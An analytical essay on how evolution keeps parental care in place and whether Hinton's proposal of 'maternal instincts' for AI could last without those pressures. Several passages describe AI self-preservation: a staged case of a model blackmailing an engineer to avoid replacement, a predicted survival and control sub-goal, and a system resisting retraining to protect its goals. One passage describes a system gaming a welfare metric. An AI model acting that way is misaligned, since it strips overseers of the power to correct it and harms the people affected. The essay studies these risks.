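# Can AI be made to care for weaker humans without the evolutionary pressures that sustain parental care?

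## What keeps parental care in place

Parental care is anything a parent does, at some disadvantage to itself, that helps its young survive or later reproduce, such as feeding, guarding, warming or carrying them. The young are weaker than the parent and can seldom force it to care for them, so biologists ask why parental care persists over thousands of generations. The question matters for artificial intelligence because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes giving AI systems something like a mother's instincts towards people, but AI systems are not related to the people they would protect.

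### Mechanisms and the selection behind them

Biologists explain parental care by two kinds of cause. The proximate cause is the mechanism that produces the behaviour now, and the ultimate cause is the selection that explains why the mechanism exists. A mother gets up at night because her infant's crying wakes her and hormones, habit and affection move her to respond, not because she calculates how many copies of her genes will reach the next generation. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) suggests that the hormone oxytocin is part of this mechanism in close relationships, and notes that lactation acts on a mother's nervous and hormonal systems and makes her feel closer to the child.

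Because the mechanisms behind parental care respond to cues, they operate even when the carer has nothing to gain. *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* reports a long-term study of a small bird in which some adults help to raise other birds' broods. Helpers had fewer offspring of their own, but on average they more than made up for this through extra surviving young among their relatives. Yet a substantial share of them were tending the young of non-relatives and gained nothing, either directly or through relatives. Selection has kept the birds' rule despite these mistakes because it is easy to follow and right often enough. Something similar may happen in people. Aktipis and colleagues suggest that calling strangers "brother", or going through an extreme ritual together, can lead to self-sacrifice with no evolutionary benefit.

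So one parent's care can run for that parent's whole life without any present selection in its favour. A lineage (a series of organisms that inherit traits from their predecessors) has no such freedom, at least in the long run. There, care lasts only if carers match non-carers in fitness, meaning expected reproductive success. An equation that George Price published in 1970 makes the bookkeeping exact. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, writes it as

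w̄Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Here p can stand for an individual's genetic tendency to care and w for its fitness; a bar marks a population average, and Δ marks a change from parents to offspring. The covariance, or selection term, is positive when individuals with a stronger tendency to care leave more offspring. The transmission term covers differences between offspring and their own parents, including those caused by mutation. If mutations mostly damage the mechanisms that produce care, the transmission term is negative, and care is maintained only while the selection term is large enough to offset it.

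### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard account of when the selection term is positive for a behaviour that costs its bearer offspring. It uses the cost C to the helper and the benefit B to the recipient, both measured in offspring, and the relatedness r between them. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* defines relatedness as the chance that two partners share a given gene variant, beyond the chance for two individuals drawn at random from the population. It is one half between parent and child and between full siblings, one quarter between half-siblings, one eighth between cousins, and zero between strangers.

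A rare gene variant that inclines a mother to care for her child spreads if the care adds more copies of the variant than it loses. For example, caring might mean that she has one fewer offspring later (C = 1), but that her existing child, better fed, has three more offspring than it otherwise would (B = 3). The offspring she gave up would have carried the variant with probability ½, so the care loses 0.5 copies on average. The existing child carries the variant with probability ½ and, if it does, passes it to half of its own young on average, so the care gains 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75 copies, for a net gain of 0.25. Both the loss and the gain include a factor of ½ for transmission from parent to offspring. Cancelling that factor gives Hamilton's rule, which states that selection favours the help when rB > C. Here r, the mother's relatedness to her child, is ½, so rB is 1.5, which is greater than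 1.

If the recipient is a stranger, r = 0. The helper still loses half a copy of the variant, but the stranger's three extra offspring carry it no more often than the rest of the population, so they do not raise its share. The rule's condition becomes 0 > 1, which is false, and raising B to 300 would not change that. A benefit to a stranger, however large, does not help the helper's lineage unless something else links the two.

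Care of one's own young can also be described more simply, because those young are the parent's own reproduction. Biologists call this direct fitness, and the gain through other relatives' offspring indirect fitness. If guarding a brood saves three young but prevents the mother from raising one next year, she has a net gain of two. Her relatedness to the young doesn't affect the comparison, since she is as closely related to those she saves as to the one she forgoes. *Extraordinary siblings* explains parental care in this way: it evolves, even though parents produce fewer offspring in total, if more of those offspring survive to reproduce. (The genetic interests of parent and child still diverge over how much care each child should get.) Relatedness can be ignored only when the young are the mother's own. If she raises an unrelated chick, she gains no fitness from it under either the direct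 account or Hamilton's rule with r = 0.

Either description works, but the two should not be combined. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, insist that each offspring should be counted only once, and they illustrate the error of double counting with a gene for helping full siblings. The gene spreads if ½B > C, where B is the benefit of helping and C is the cost. If an analyst credits a helper both with the young it adds to its siblings' broods and with the young that its siblings' help adds to its own, the condition becomes B > C. With a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 1, double counting would lead the analyst to predict that the gene will spread, when in fact it declines.

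### How general is the rule?

Biologists have argued over this since 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson, who had earlier been one of the theory's main proponents, attacked inclusive fitness in *Nature*. Inclusive fitness is Hamilton's measure, which adds an individual's effects on its own reproduction to its effects on the reproduction of others, weighted by relatedness. *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) recounts that one of the replies had 137 signatories. The critics argued that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds", while the defenders said inclusive fitness was as general as the genetic theory of natural selection.

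Both claims are defensible, because the two camps define B and C differently. The defenders treat them as regression coefficients fitted to whatever happened in the population. Birch (2017), in *The inclusive fitness controversy*, concedes that this makes the rule close to a tautology. He compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if she wins more than 269 electoral votes, which is true and useful for sorting explanations but doesn't help with forecasting. If B and C are instead fixed effects of an act, those effects must add up simply for the rule to hold. Van Veelen reports a consensus that the classical rule works where the effects are linear and independent of what the partner does, and he adds terms for cases where they are not.

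The extra terms can change whether selection favours helping. Suppose helping lowers an individual's fitness by 1, and each partner gains 3 only if both help. For unrelated partners, van Veelen's condition then reduces to 3p̄ > 1, so selection favours helping once more than a third of the population helps. Adults who hunt together might meet that condition, but this benefit would do little to favour care of a helpless infant, because the infant doesn't help in return.

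The dispute leaves the case for parental care mostly unaffected, because nobody in it thinks that an organism recovers the reproductive success it gives up by helping strangers. Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, re-examined the 2010 model, which concerned sterile insect workers, and found that relatedness was both important and causal. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, replied that such rebuttals rested on dubious mathematics. By then the two sides had moved closer. According to Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, the critics now said only that other factors decide the outcome if relatedness is high and constant, which already follows from Hamilton's rule. Birch observes that both sides accept that selection through kin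 occurs. More recently, Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomed van Veelen's work as part of a framework for the non-additive cases, while Wild and West were answering a newer group of critics, who want to replace inclusive fitness in the textbooks.

### Shared fitness

Helping can also raise the helper's own fitness when the two organisms are unrelated. If one organism does better whenever another does well, it has a stake in the other's survival. In 2005 the biologist Gilbert Roberts formalised this: helping is favoured when sB > C. *Cooperating to show that you care* (Barclay, Bliege Bird and colleagues, 2021) presents the formula as a generalisation of Hamilton's rule. *Honesty and dishonesty in gossip strategies* explains the stake, s, as a measure of how far changes in one party's fitness go along with changes in the other's. With B = 3 and C = 1, any stake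 above one third is enough. If a partner's three extra offspring bring the helper one and a half of its own, s is one half, the same weight Hamilton's rule gives a child.

Aktipis and colleagues call the relation fitness interdependence and compare it to a Ferris wheel. Two riders in the same car rise and fall together, riders in opposite cars rise at each other's expense, and a person on the platform is unaffected. Their human examples include couples with children, soldiers who depend on one another for survival, and the *osotua* ("umbilical cord") partnerships of Maasai herders. In these partnerships, a herder in need asks for livestock and the partner gives it without expecting repayment, which makes both herds more likely to survive a bad year. *Inclusive fitness for in-laws* adds relatives by marriage, who have a common interest in the next generation even if they share no recent ancestry.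 *Measuring perceived fitness interdependence between humans and non-humans* points out that members of different species can also be interdependent, positively in mutualism and negatively in predation and parasitism.

None of this requires a bargain, because, as Barclay and colleagues stress, the recipient may be doing what suits it, unaware of the helper. If its activity happens to benefit the helper, keeping it alive is worth some sacrifice, even when nobody sees the help. They describe Martu women in Australia's Western Desert, among whom better hunters give away a larger proportion of their catch than less successful ones. The women explain this by the trust and goodwill that hold a camp together, and a camp that stays together gives every member company, childcare and protection.

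Two properties of a stake in another's welfare make it an awkward substitute for kinship. It can be one-sided, since a weak party may depend entirely on a strong one that hardly depends on it. It can also change. Barclay and colleagues mention people who are about to leave a group, skills that improve or fade, and new conflicts of interest. Relatedness is more stable than a partner's usefulness, because a child remains its mother's child whatever it does.

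Other individuals can also help sustain care by rewarding those who give it or punishing those who withhold it, which Birch counts among the direct benefits to the actor. Relatedness, shared fitness, and these rewards and penalties can together be called the fitness structure of care. On Birch's scheme, if a trait lowers its bearer's lifetime reproduction and still spreads, then either relatives gain enough to make up for the loss, or something other than selection (chance, migration, mutation) is causing the spread. If such a trait persists without spreading, it might have no remaining support and be disappearing slowly.

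### Four ways for care to erode

Relaxed selection occurs when a change in the environment weakens or removes the selection that maintained a trait. Blind cave fish are the familiar example. Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) reviewed such cases in *Relaxed selection in the wild* and warn that no clear prediction follows when a strong source of selection disappears. The trait may gain another use, linger, shrink or vanish. A protective disposition, meaning a stable tendency to guard another's welfare at some sacrifice of one's own aims, can weaken in four ways. Selection against the burden of care and decay through mutation and chance both require successive generations, while new learning and deliberate self-change can happen within a single agent that never reproduces.

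Many traits have disadvantages that are outweighed by a larger benefit, and selection can act against these traits once the benefit is gone. Lahti and colleagues describe mosquitoes with a modified enzyme that protects them from insecticide but works less well in their nervous system. Where nobody sprays, the resistant mosquitoes grow smaller, survive the winter less often and fall prey more easily. Care has a similar disadvantage, because an animal that gives food away loses it whether or not it gets anything in return. Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey (2022), in *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours*, call it reversed selection when a trait has become harmful overall rather than merely useless, and they expect the trait to be more likely to disappear in that case.

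The greater the reproductive disadvantage of caring, the faster carers decline relative to non-carers. In the simplest case, where each offspring copies a single parent, a 10 per cent disadvantage halves the ratio of carers to non-carers in about seven generations, and a 1 per cent disadvantage halves it in about 69. Real populations can lose a trait as quickly as in the faster case. Lahti and colleagues describe worms that lost most of their resistance to cadmium within 9 to 18 generations of a pollution clean-up, though non-resistant immigrants probably sped up the change.

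Selection does not act on a disposition that has no effect on fitness, perhaps because nothing ever triggers it. Mutations then accumulate in the genes behind it, and drift, the random rise and fall of variants, can spread the damaged versions through the population. *An estimate of fitness reduction from mutation accumulation in a mammal* (Chebib, Jonas and colleagues, 2024) describes the classical test, which is to breed small lines for many generations with selection largely removed and measure the decline in fitness. Microbes, invertebrates and plants generally do decline, and the paper extends the method to a mammal. Lahti and colleagues report a loss of sexual fitness of only 0.0001 to 0.001 per year in wild aspen trees, which can spread for centuries by cloning.

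Behaviour often outlasts the physical traits that go with it. California ground squirrels from the Lake Tahoe basin have lived without snakes for an estimated 70,000 years and have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, yet they still recognise rattlesnakes and throw sand at them. Arctic ground squirrels, after some three million years without snakes, do not recognise them. Rayner and colleagues also cite guppies that kept schooling for about 50 generations after researchers moved them to streams with few predators, while their colours and life histories evolved. They offer two explanations. Behaviour that appears only on cue does little to reduce fitness when the cue is absent, and the nervous circuits behind it may serve other functions that selection still maintains. They acknowledge that nobody has tested the general pattern quantitatively.

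This comfort probably applies less to care than it seems to. An unused fear of snakes takes almost no resources to keep, but a disposition to care is triggered whenever there are young about, and acting on it uses food and time and carries risk. Care should last longest where its trigger has disappeared along with the selection pressure. Even there, some parts of it may decline faster than others, as Bladon, Pascoal and colleagues (2023) found in burying beetles in *The evolutionary demise of a social interaction*.

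**New learning.** Moose that grow up where predators have disappeared are less watchful, even if they meet predators as adults, but mothers who lose calves to returning wolves soon become vigilant. Lahti and colleagues use this case to distinguish change within a lifetime from evolution, since each animal's genes stay the same. Some changes within a lifetime are permanent, as in wingless ant castes, where development shuts off wing growth for good. Experience could likewise weaken a carer's care within a season, long before selection could act.

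An agent that can examine its own motives may decide to change them. People can do this only in part; a parent worn out by worry can try to become less anxious, with mixed results. An agent with full access to its own workings could remove a protective disposition in one step. It would also have a reason to refuse, because it currently cares about the one it protects and would expect the change to harm them. That reason is only as strong as the care itself, and an agent with several aims might give up care to serve another aim.

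The same choice arises when an agent designs its successor instead of editing itself. For AI systems, fitness means how far a design gets copied, deployed or carried into later versions. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies Price's equation to AIs that design their successors and finds that average fitness is sure to rise only when mutation rates are very low. A designed difference between an AI system and its successor would enter the equation through the transmission term, so a lineage could lose care in one generation even while the systems that care were reproducing well.

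### Questions for any case of care

The same five questions apply to a mother, a guard dog or a machine:

1. Who helps whom, and how far does the helper depend on the recipient in return?
2. What installed the disposition: natural selection, a breeder, training, or a rule that a designer wrote?
3. What repays it: kinship, a stake in the recipient, or rewards and penalties from others?
4. Which of those supports went missing, and did the trigger for care go with it?
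5. How long did the disposition last afterwards, in generations or in the experience of a single agent?

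## Geoffrey Hinton's proposal of maternal instincts for AI

On 12 August 2025, at the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers build "maternal instincts" into AI so that it would keep protecting people once it became smarter than them. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks and has warned about the dangers of AI since leaving Google in 2023. He often puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, though he told the podcaster Steven Bartlett that the figure was "just gut", in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed.

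### From Las Vegas to Vienna

Hinton said at Ai4 that technology companies plan to keep people dominant and AI submissive. Egan quotes his response to this plan in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*: "That's not going to work." Hinton said the systems will be much smarter than people and will find ways around any restraint, much as an adult can bribe a three-year-old with candy. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*, he wanted "AI mothers rather than AI assistants" so that the systems would still care about people after overtaking them. He admitted that he did not know how to build such systems and urged researchers to work on the problem.

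Hinton has repeated the idea many times since. In December 2025 he discussed it with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, and GZERO Media (2025) presented caring AI as one of the few projects on which rival governments might cooperate. Later that month, in an interview for the business site TMTPost, he told Zhao (2025) that people should accept an intelligence that cares more about them than about itself. He expected the heads of the large technology companies to resist. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) mentions a Canadian radio interview from February 2026 and quotes him as saying that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother".

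MIT IMES's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026) reports that Hinton, in a lecture of the same title at MIT in May 2026, proposed a way to reframe the problem of living with superintelligent AI. Magdaleno (2026), in *KI als Mutter*, describes the model he presented on 20 October at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife, as a mother programmed to look after a helpless baby. Magdaleno adds that Hinton thinks it very likely that systems far better than people at almost any intellectual task will appear within the next decade. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* quotes an interview in which he said of making AI care, "If we don't do that, we're toast." The programme for his Vienna Gödel Lecture three days after Starmus, in TU Wien Informatics' *Vienna Gödel Lecture 2026 with Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), again listed a reframing of coexistence, along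 with the risks of releasing AI agents "designed to maximize profits".

Five claims support the proposal:

- A superintelligent AI will try to stay alive and to gain control.
- People will not be able to keep such a system submissive.
- A mother and her baby are the one known case of a less intelligent party guiding a more intelligent one.
- Developers can build care into a system separately from capability.
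- A caring system that was able to remove its care would not want to.

### Survival, control and submission

Hinton argues that a capable AI system will try to keep existing even if nobody gives it a will to live. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in an interview excerpted in mindrevolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, that such a system will "create the sub-goal of continuing to exist", because it cannot finish any task once somebody has switched it off. More control also helps with most tasks. Egan illustrates the worry with a model that tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair to avoid being replaced. The model's developer staged the scenario with invented emails, so it is evidence that a model can arrive at such a plan, but only weak evidence of how often one would.

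The reasoning is most convincing for systems with long, open-ended goals, because a system that has an hour to book a train ticket gains little from still running a week later.

An AI with maternal instincts would probably still want survival and control, which is a problem for Hinton's proposal. It would want them for the sake of the people it cared for, because it couldn't look after them once it was switched off and could look after them better if it had more power. Hinton has to hope that a system which cares more about people than about itself would give up power whenever that was better for them, but the system would first have to agree that it was better.

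Hinton's case against relying on AI to stay submissive rests mainly on precedent. He asked Kantrowitz how many examples he knew of a much smarter thing being controlled by a much less smart one, and Kantrowitz answered zero. But people have never dealt with anything much smarter than themselves, so the absence of examples is weaker evidence than it seems. Less clever people control cleverer ones all the time. Voters dismiss governments, and company boards dismiss engineers whose work they couldn't do. They do this through numbers, law and money, but the gap in intelligence is fairly small, and Hinton expects a much larger one between people and AI. At Starmus he said that machines may come to understand things that human brains cannot, just as rats will never understand prime numbers.

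Hinton still supports outside restraint on AI. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI containment body (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). This is compatible with his proposal for maternal instincts if containment gives researchers time to study how to make AI care, or limits the damage when a first attempt goes wrong.

### Whether the baby controls the mother

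Hinton describes a baby as controlling its mother. This is true in a loose sense, since a newborn's cry makes its mother get up, but the cry has this effect only because her nervous system already responds to it. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy told National Geographic (2018) that hormones during pregnancy prime a mother to respond to her infant, and that after the birth she responds to its cues "step by step". This response evolved because mothers who had it left more surviving young.

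A baby controls its mother much as a thermostat controls a furnace. The thermostat's signal is weak, and it determines when the furnace burns only because somebody wired the two together. The baby likewise didn't install its mother's motives, so the example shows that a weak party can guide a strong one whose motives already suit it, but not that the weak party can install such motives.

The baby's influence over its mother also falls short of control. A mother weans her child while it still wants milk, and in many species mothers reduce or withdraw care when food is short.

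Developers would have to choose which signals an AI responds to and make the response strong enough to outweigh its other aims, as natural selection did for mothers. People have one advantage over a baby, because they exist before the AI that would care for them and can test it. But maternal care evolved through the failures of an enormous number of mothers, and people might not survive one failed superintelligence.

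Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, objects that the premise is poor science even when applied to humans. Many women feel no immediate bond with their newborn, and researchers have repeatedly found that attachment often grows with experience. This seems to me to correct the word "instinct" more than it refutes the plan.

An AI system would acquire its care through training, so a bond that people learn is a closer precedent than one that starts automatically at birth. Pregnancy isn't essential to such a bond, since Hrdy and her husband both had a rise in oxytocin when they became grandparents. But later experience can also change learned care.

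At Ai4, Hinton said that mothers look after their babies because of social pressure as well as instinct. Relatives, neighbours and courts notice and punish neglect, which is one of the evolutionary pressures that sustain parental care. An AI mother would need similar pressure, but if Hinton is right that people cannot keep AI submissive, they could not apply it for long. Other AI systems might be able to, provided that they also cared about people.

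An unsigned commentary on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网), *图灵奖和诺奖双料得主辛顿绝望改口* (2026), objects on evolutionary grounds that AI systems are not people's kin, so under Hamilton's rule they have no reason to make sacrifices for people. But the rule applies to lineages under selection, and an individual AI system could still care for people, just as some long-tailed tits feed the chicks of strangers.

### Care as something separate from capability

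Hinton wants AI research to aim at more than making machines smarter, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. He assumes that intelligence does not bring care with it, and that developers can add care on purpose. The first assumption is plausible, because people of equal intelligence differ widely in how much they care about others, and someone may understand what hurts another person without wanting to prevent it.

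Adding care on purpose is harder. In current language models, the same numerical weights produce both skills and dispositions, so developers have no separate part for care that they could inspect or lock. They adjust dispositions by training the whole model further. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that training would reproduce human niceness, because that niceness arose under particular evolutionary conditions.

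Care is also partly a skill, because a carer has to recognise what is good for someone else. A more capable system will form more elaborate ideas about that than its trainers had in mind. A disposition that looked right in a less capable system could therefore lead to strange acts in a more capable one, even if the disposition were just as strong.

### Would a caring system keep its care?

Hinton said at Ai4 that most AI systems with a maternal instinct "won't want to get rid of" it, because they would not want people to die. He told Zhao that most mothers would refuse to turn off their maternal instincts, even if doing so made their lives easier, because they know that the child would suffer. He argued that an AI system able to rewrite its own code would refuse for the same reason.

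The general argument is older than Hinton's use of it; the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both made it years earlier. An agent judges every plan by the goals it has now, and that includes a plan to change those goals. Suppose a system gives weight w to people's welfare and 1 − w to everything else it wants. It estimates that removing its care would harm people by an amount h and advance its other aims by an amount g. It will refuse the change when

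wh > (1 − w)g

If h is 10 and g is 2, any w above one sixth is enough. If people are badly in the way of the AI's other aims, so that g is 30 while h is still 10, w has to exceed three quarters. Hinton's condition that AI should care more about people than about itself corresponds roughly to w above one half, which guarantees a refusal only while g is no larger than h. The system also makes these estimates itself, and it might persuade itself that people would manage well without its care.

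The same kind of reasoning leads Hinton to expect AI to seek survival. Anyone who rejects that reasoning as a case for AI being dangerous can't then rely on it for reassurance that AI will care for people.

Even where the argument holds, it covers only changes that the system foresees, understands and is free to refuse. Retraining may not meet those conditions. Developers usually update models without asking them, and an update meant to make a system faster or more profitable might slightly weaken its care as a side effect. If each round removed 1 per cent of the weight the system gives to people's welfare, a weight of 0.9 would fall to about 0.45 after 69 rounds. The original system would have refused that change in a single step, but each later version would defend only its own, slightly lower weight.

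A system could resist all retraining to protect its care. That would be a serious problem if the care was faulty from the start, because a system with a mistaken idea of what is good for people has just as much reason to protect that idea. Developers want care that lasts and that they can correct, but the goal-preservation argument only supports the claim that it would last.

An AI's care for humans could also be lost when the AI is copied or replaced. Literal copying errors are a minor threat, because computers copy files almost perfectly and a careful system could check each copy against the original. The risk is larger when a system trains a successor from scratch. It would then have to reproduce its care by a process it may not fully understand, and it could fail even if it sincerely wanted to pass that care on.

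Competition can make caring AI systems rarer even if those systems keep their goals. Hinton said "most", which allows for some systems that drop their care or never had it. If caring systems spread more slowly than the others, their share shrinks with each round of copying. In his 2024 Romanes Lecture at Oxford, before he proposed AI mothers, Hinton warned that superintelligences competing for resources would begin to evolve, and that the more aggressive ones would win. A defender of AI mothers could reply that the caring systems would foresee this and restrain the rest. That might work if they had a large lead at the start and could restrain rivals without becoming ruthless themselves.

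Hinton sounded less certain about self-modification in October 2026 than he had with Zhao. EconoTimes, citing the Spanish news agency EFE, reports that at Starmus he questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would last if the AI could change its own code.

### Replies from Thagard, LeCun and Li

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects, as Boran reports, that maternal instincts in humans depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. In his view, a machine can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how it will behave once incentives change. The hormones involved in maternal care include oestrogen, progesterone, prolactin and oxytocin, according to illuminem.

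One answer is that a baby needs the caring behaviour, which different machinery might also produce. Hinton would go further. According to the announcement of his Vienna lecture, he argues that AI systems can have subjective experiences much as people do. Whether he is right matters less here than it may appear, because he is asking for systems that reliably protect people. A system could do that without feeling anything, and one with warm feelings would fail to do it if those feelings faded under pressure.

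Thagard's objection is stronger if it is about whether care would last. A mother can't lower her oxytocin by deciding to, and her body keeps prompting her to care for her child even when she is tired or resentful. An AI with access to its own code might have nothing similar to keep it caring apart from its deliberate choices. Biology doesn't guarantee care either, since human care also weakens when circumstances change.

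Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, replied that developers should hard-wire such instincts as guardrails. illuminem quotes two of these guardrails, "submission to humans" and "empathy", and adds simpler rules such as not running people over. LeCun calls the approach objective-driven AI. Such a system predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the action that best meets its objectives. The guardrails apply to every plan it considers.

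LeCun keeps the submission that Hinton rejects, but their views are more similar than this suggests. Hinton's warning that clever systems will get around restraints applies to restraints that conflict with the system's goals, and in LeCun's design submission would be one of those goals. They still disagree about what should happen when obedience and care conflict. If a person orders the system to help with something that will ruin them, an assistant would obey, while a системa modeled on a mother might refuse.

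Hard-wiring would protect the guardrails from gradual retraining, an advantage over a disposition that training has spread through the weights. But it would not constrain a successor built with different wiring. "Empathy" is also much harder to specify than a rule against running people over. Developers would need to measure how people are faring, and a powerful system might find ways to score well on that measure while people fared badly.

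Fei-Fei Li, who runs the AI company World Labs and is an old friend of Hinton's, rejected the framing the day after his talk. She told CNN that she wants "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency", and that no one should be asked to give up their dignity or choose to do so. Hinton's answer is in effect a prediction: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." If those are the only two outcomes, dignity is a poor reason to reject an AI that parents us.

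Li speaks of AI as a tool, however powerful, and much of her disagreement with Hinton is about whether it will remain one. If it does, people have no reason to depend on it as babies depend on a mother. If AI systems become agents that outclass people, her principle describes what would be worth keeping but doesn't explain how to keep it. She could fairly answer that companies are choosing to build such agents, and that Hinton treats their choice as inevitable. He said at Starmus, according to EconoTimes, that AI's potential benefits were too great to abandon the technology.

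Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI and now runs the alignment company Softmax, suggested a third arrangement at the same conference: collaborative relationships between people and AI. This resembles shared fitness in evolution. It avoids the indignity that troubles Li, but it depends on people still having something AI systems need.

Boran objects to the metaphor partly over gender, because it treats self-sacrifice as natural in women, and partly over accountability. Hinton sees it as an advantage that you can't fire your mother. Boran wants governance instead, and firing is one of its simplest forms. Human mothers are harder to dismiss than assistants, but courts can remove children from dangerous mothers.

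### Care that breeds dependence

If AI systems succeeded in looking after people devotedly for centuries, people might lose the ability to look after themselves. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this enfeeblement and pictures humanity as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks the loss would go beyond practical knowledge. He argues that caring about anything takes practice in noticing what matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees and coordinating with others. A system that settles every uncertainty and drafts every message removes the occasions for that practice. Rousse's argument is conceptual, and he offers no measurements of such a decline.

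He also gives the best reply, drawn from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the writer Brian Christian, which is that good caregivers support the other person's growing independence. On this view, a mother who does everything for her child is caring badly, and an AI mother worth building would make people do some things for themselves. Christian adds that carers often act against what someone wants at the moment, for that person's good. Parents do this with toddlers every day, but a system that did it to adults who couldn't dismiss it would be close to what Li fears. Rousse accordingly says that ethical care must also respect autonomy, accountability, reciprocity and non-domination.

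The comparison with children fails in one respect, because children grow up and can judge after twenty years or so how their mother treated them, while people would not catch up with a superintelligence. According to Teneriffa News' *Hinton auf Teneriffa* (2026), Hinton said in Tenerife, the day before his Starmus talk on AI mothers, that people might simply have to believe a far superior AI. If so, they could hardly tell good care from bad.

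Human dependence on AI would also weaken whatever kept AI's care for people in place. AI systems and their makers have some stake in human welfare while people still run power stations, write training data and pay for services. As people hand over these roles, that stake shrinks, and people become less able to notice that a system's care is fading and to retrain it.

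## Mothers who limit or withdraw care

Hinton's model is a mother with one baby. Most mothers have other children, or may have them later, and food or time that goes to one child can't go to the rest. Selection therefore favours mothers who ration their care, even though their relatedness to each child is one half.

### The point at which a parent stops giving

In 1972 the biologist Robert Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves its chance of surviving and reduces the parent's ability to invest in others. A hen that feeds a worm to one chick is investing in it, because no other chick can eat that worm. Watching for hawks takes effort but isn't investment under this definition, because the hen can protect ten chicks as easily as one.

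Two years later Trivers used this definition to explain why parents and offspring should disagree about how much investment is enough. *Troubled sleep* sets out the reasoning in terms of genes. Suppose one more unit of investment benefits the present child by B and harms the mother's other offspring by C. A gene variant in the mother has an even chance of being in each of her children, so gains and losses among them count equally, and selection on mothers favours giving the unit when B > C. A variant in the child has only a one-half chance of also being in a full sibling, so selection on the child favours taking the unit when B > ½C. This is Hamilton's rule applied to a child that could leave the unit for its siblings. If the siblings have a different father, the condition is B > ¼C.

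Early units of care usually matter more than later ones. Suppose that the xth unit brings the child a benefit of 12/x and that every unit costs its siblings 2. Each party does best by stopping where the benefit of the last unit has fallen to the cost as that party's genes "count" it:

- for the mother, 12/x = 2, so x = 6;
- for a child with full siblings, 12/x = 1, so x = 12;
- for a child with half-siblings, 12/x = ½, so x = 24.

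Mother and child agree about the first six units. Six more would benefit the child by about 7.8 in total but reduce its full siblings' benefit by 12, a net loss to the mother of about 4.2 across her family. The siblings' loss counts only half as much in selection on the child, so the child would still have a net gain of about 1.8.

The same arithmetic applies to a mother who gives nothing. If a child is so sickly that the xth unit brings it only 1.5/x, even the first unit brings it less than the 2 its siblings lose, and selection favours a mother who gives none. The child would still gain by taking that unit, since 1.5 is more than 1. Scarcity also reduces what a mother gives. If a bad season doubles the siblings' loss per unit, a healthy child's share falls from six units to three. Relatedness stays at one half throughout, and only the child's prospects or the value of the food elsewhere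 changes.

### Blood sugar in pregnancy

In *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy*, Haig (1993) applied this argument to pregnancy, which biologists had commonly viewed as cooperation. Haig predicted an escalation in which selection on fetal genes increases the transfer of nutrients to the fetus and selection on maternal genes limits it.

In his account of blood sugar, cells from the embryo invade the lining of the womb early in pregnancy and turn its arteries into wide vessels that cannot constrict. The mother can then no longer reduce the sugar in the blood that reaches the placenta without also reducing the supply to her own tissues. The placenta releases hormones directly into her blood, and one of them, human placental lactogen, makes her body respond less to insulin. Sugar then stays in her blood longer after a meal, and the fetus can draw on it. Her body counters this by producing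 more insulin. If it can't produce enough, she develops gestational diabetes.

*Metabolic associations of human placental lactogen in pregnancies at high metabolic risk* reports that near term the placenta secretes about a gram of placental lactogen a day, a much higher rate than for any other protein hormone. We would expect such a high output if mothers had evolved to respond less and less to the hormone. But the same paper describes the precise hormonal causes of insulin resistance in pregnancy as incompletely understood. Some women have had uncomplicated pregnancies with babies who lacked the genes for placental lactogen, so it can't be the only hormone involved.

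*Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism* provides more direct evidence from an experiment on mice. Researchers deleted the gene *Igf2* in the placental cells that make hormones. The placenta kept its normal structure, but its hormone production changed and the mothers did not develop the usual insulin resistance. Their fetuses grew poorly and had low blood sugar.

Normally, only the copy of *Igf2* inherited from the father is active. The one-quarter relatedness in Trivers's rule for half-siblings is an average. A variant that a child inherits from its mother has a one-half chance of being in her next child, but if that child has a different father, a variant from the first father is no more likely to be there than in a stranger. Selection on genes that are active only when inherited from the father therefore gives less weight to the mother's later children. *Genomic Imprinting and the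 Evolutionary Psychology of Human Kinship* (2011) predicts that such genes will increase a child's demands on its mother, and that genes active only when inherited from the mother will reduce them. It predicts a smaller difference where couples stay together, since the mother's next child then probably has the same father.

The conflict between mother and offspring has limits even in the womb, because a fetus needs its mother alive and well. *Nausea, vomiting and conflict in pregnancy* says that selection on fetuses favours higher maternal blood sugar, "but not too high".

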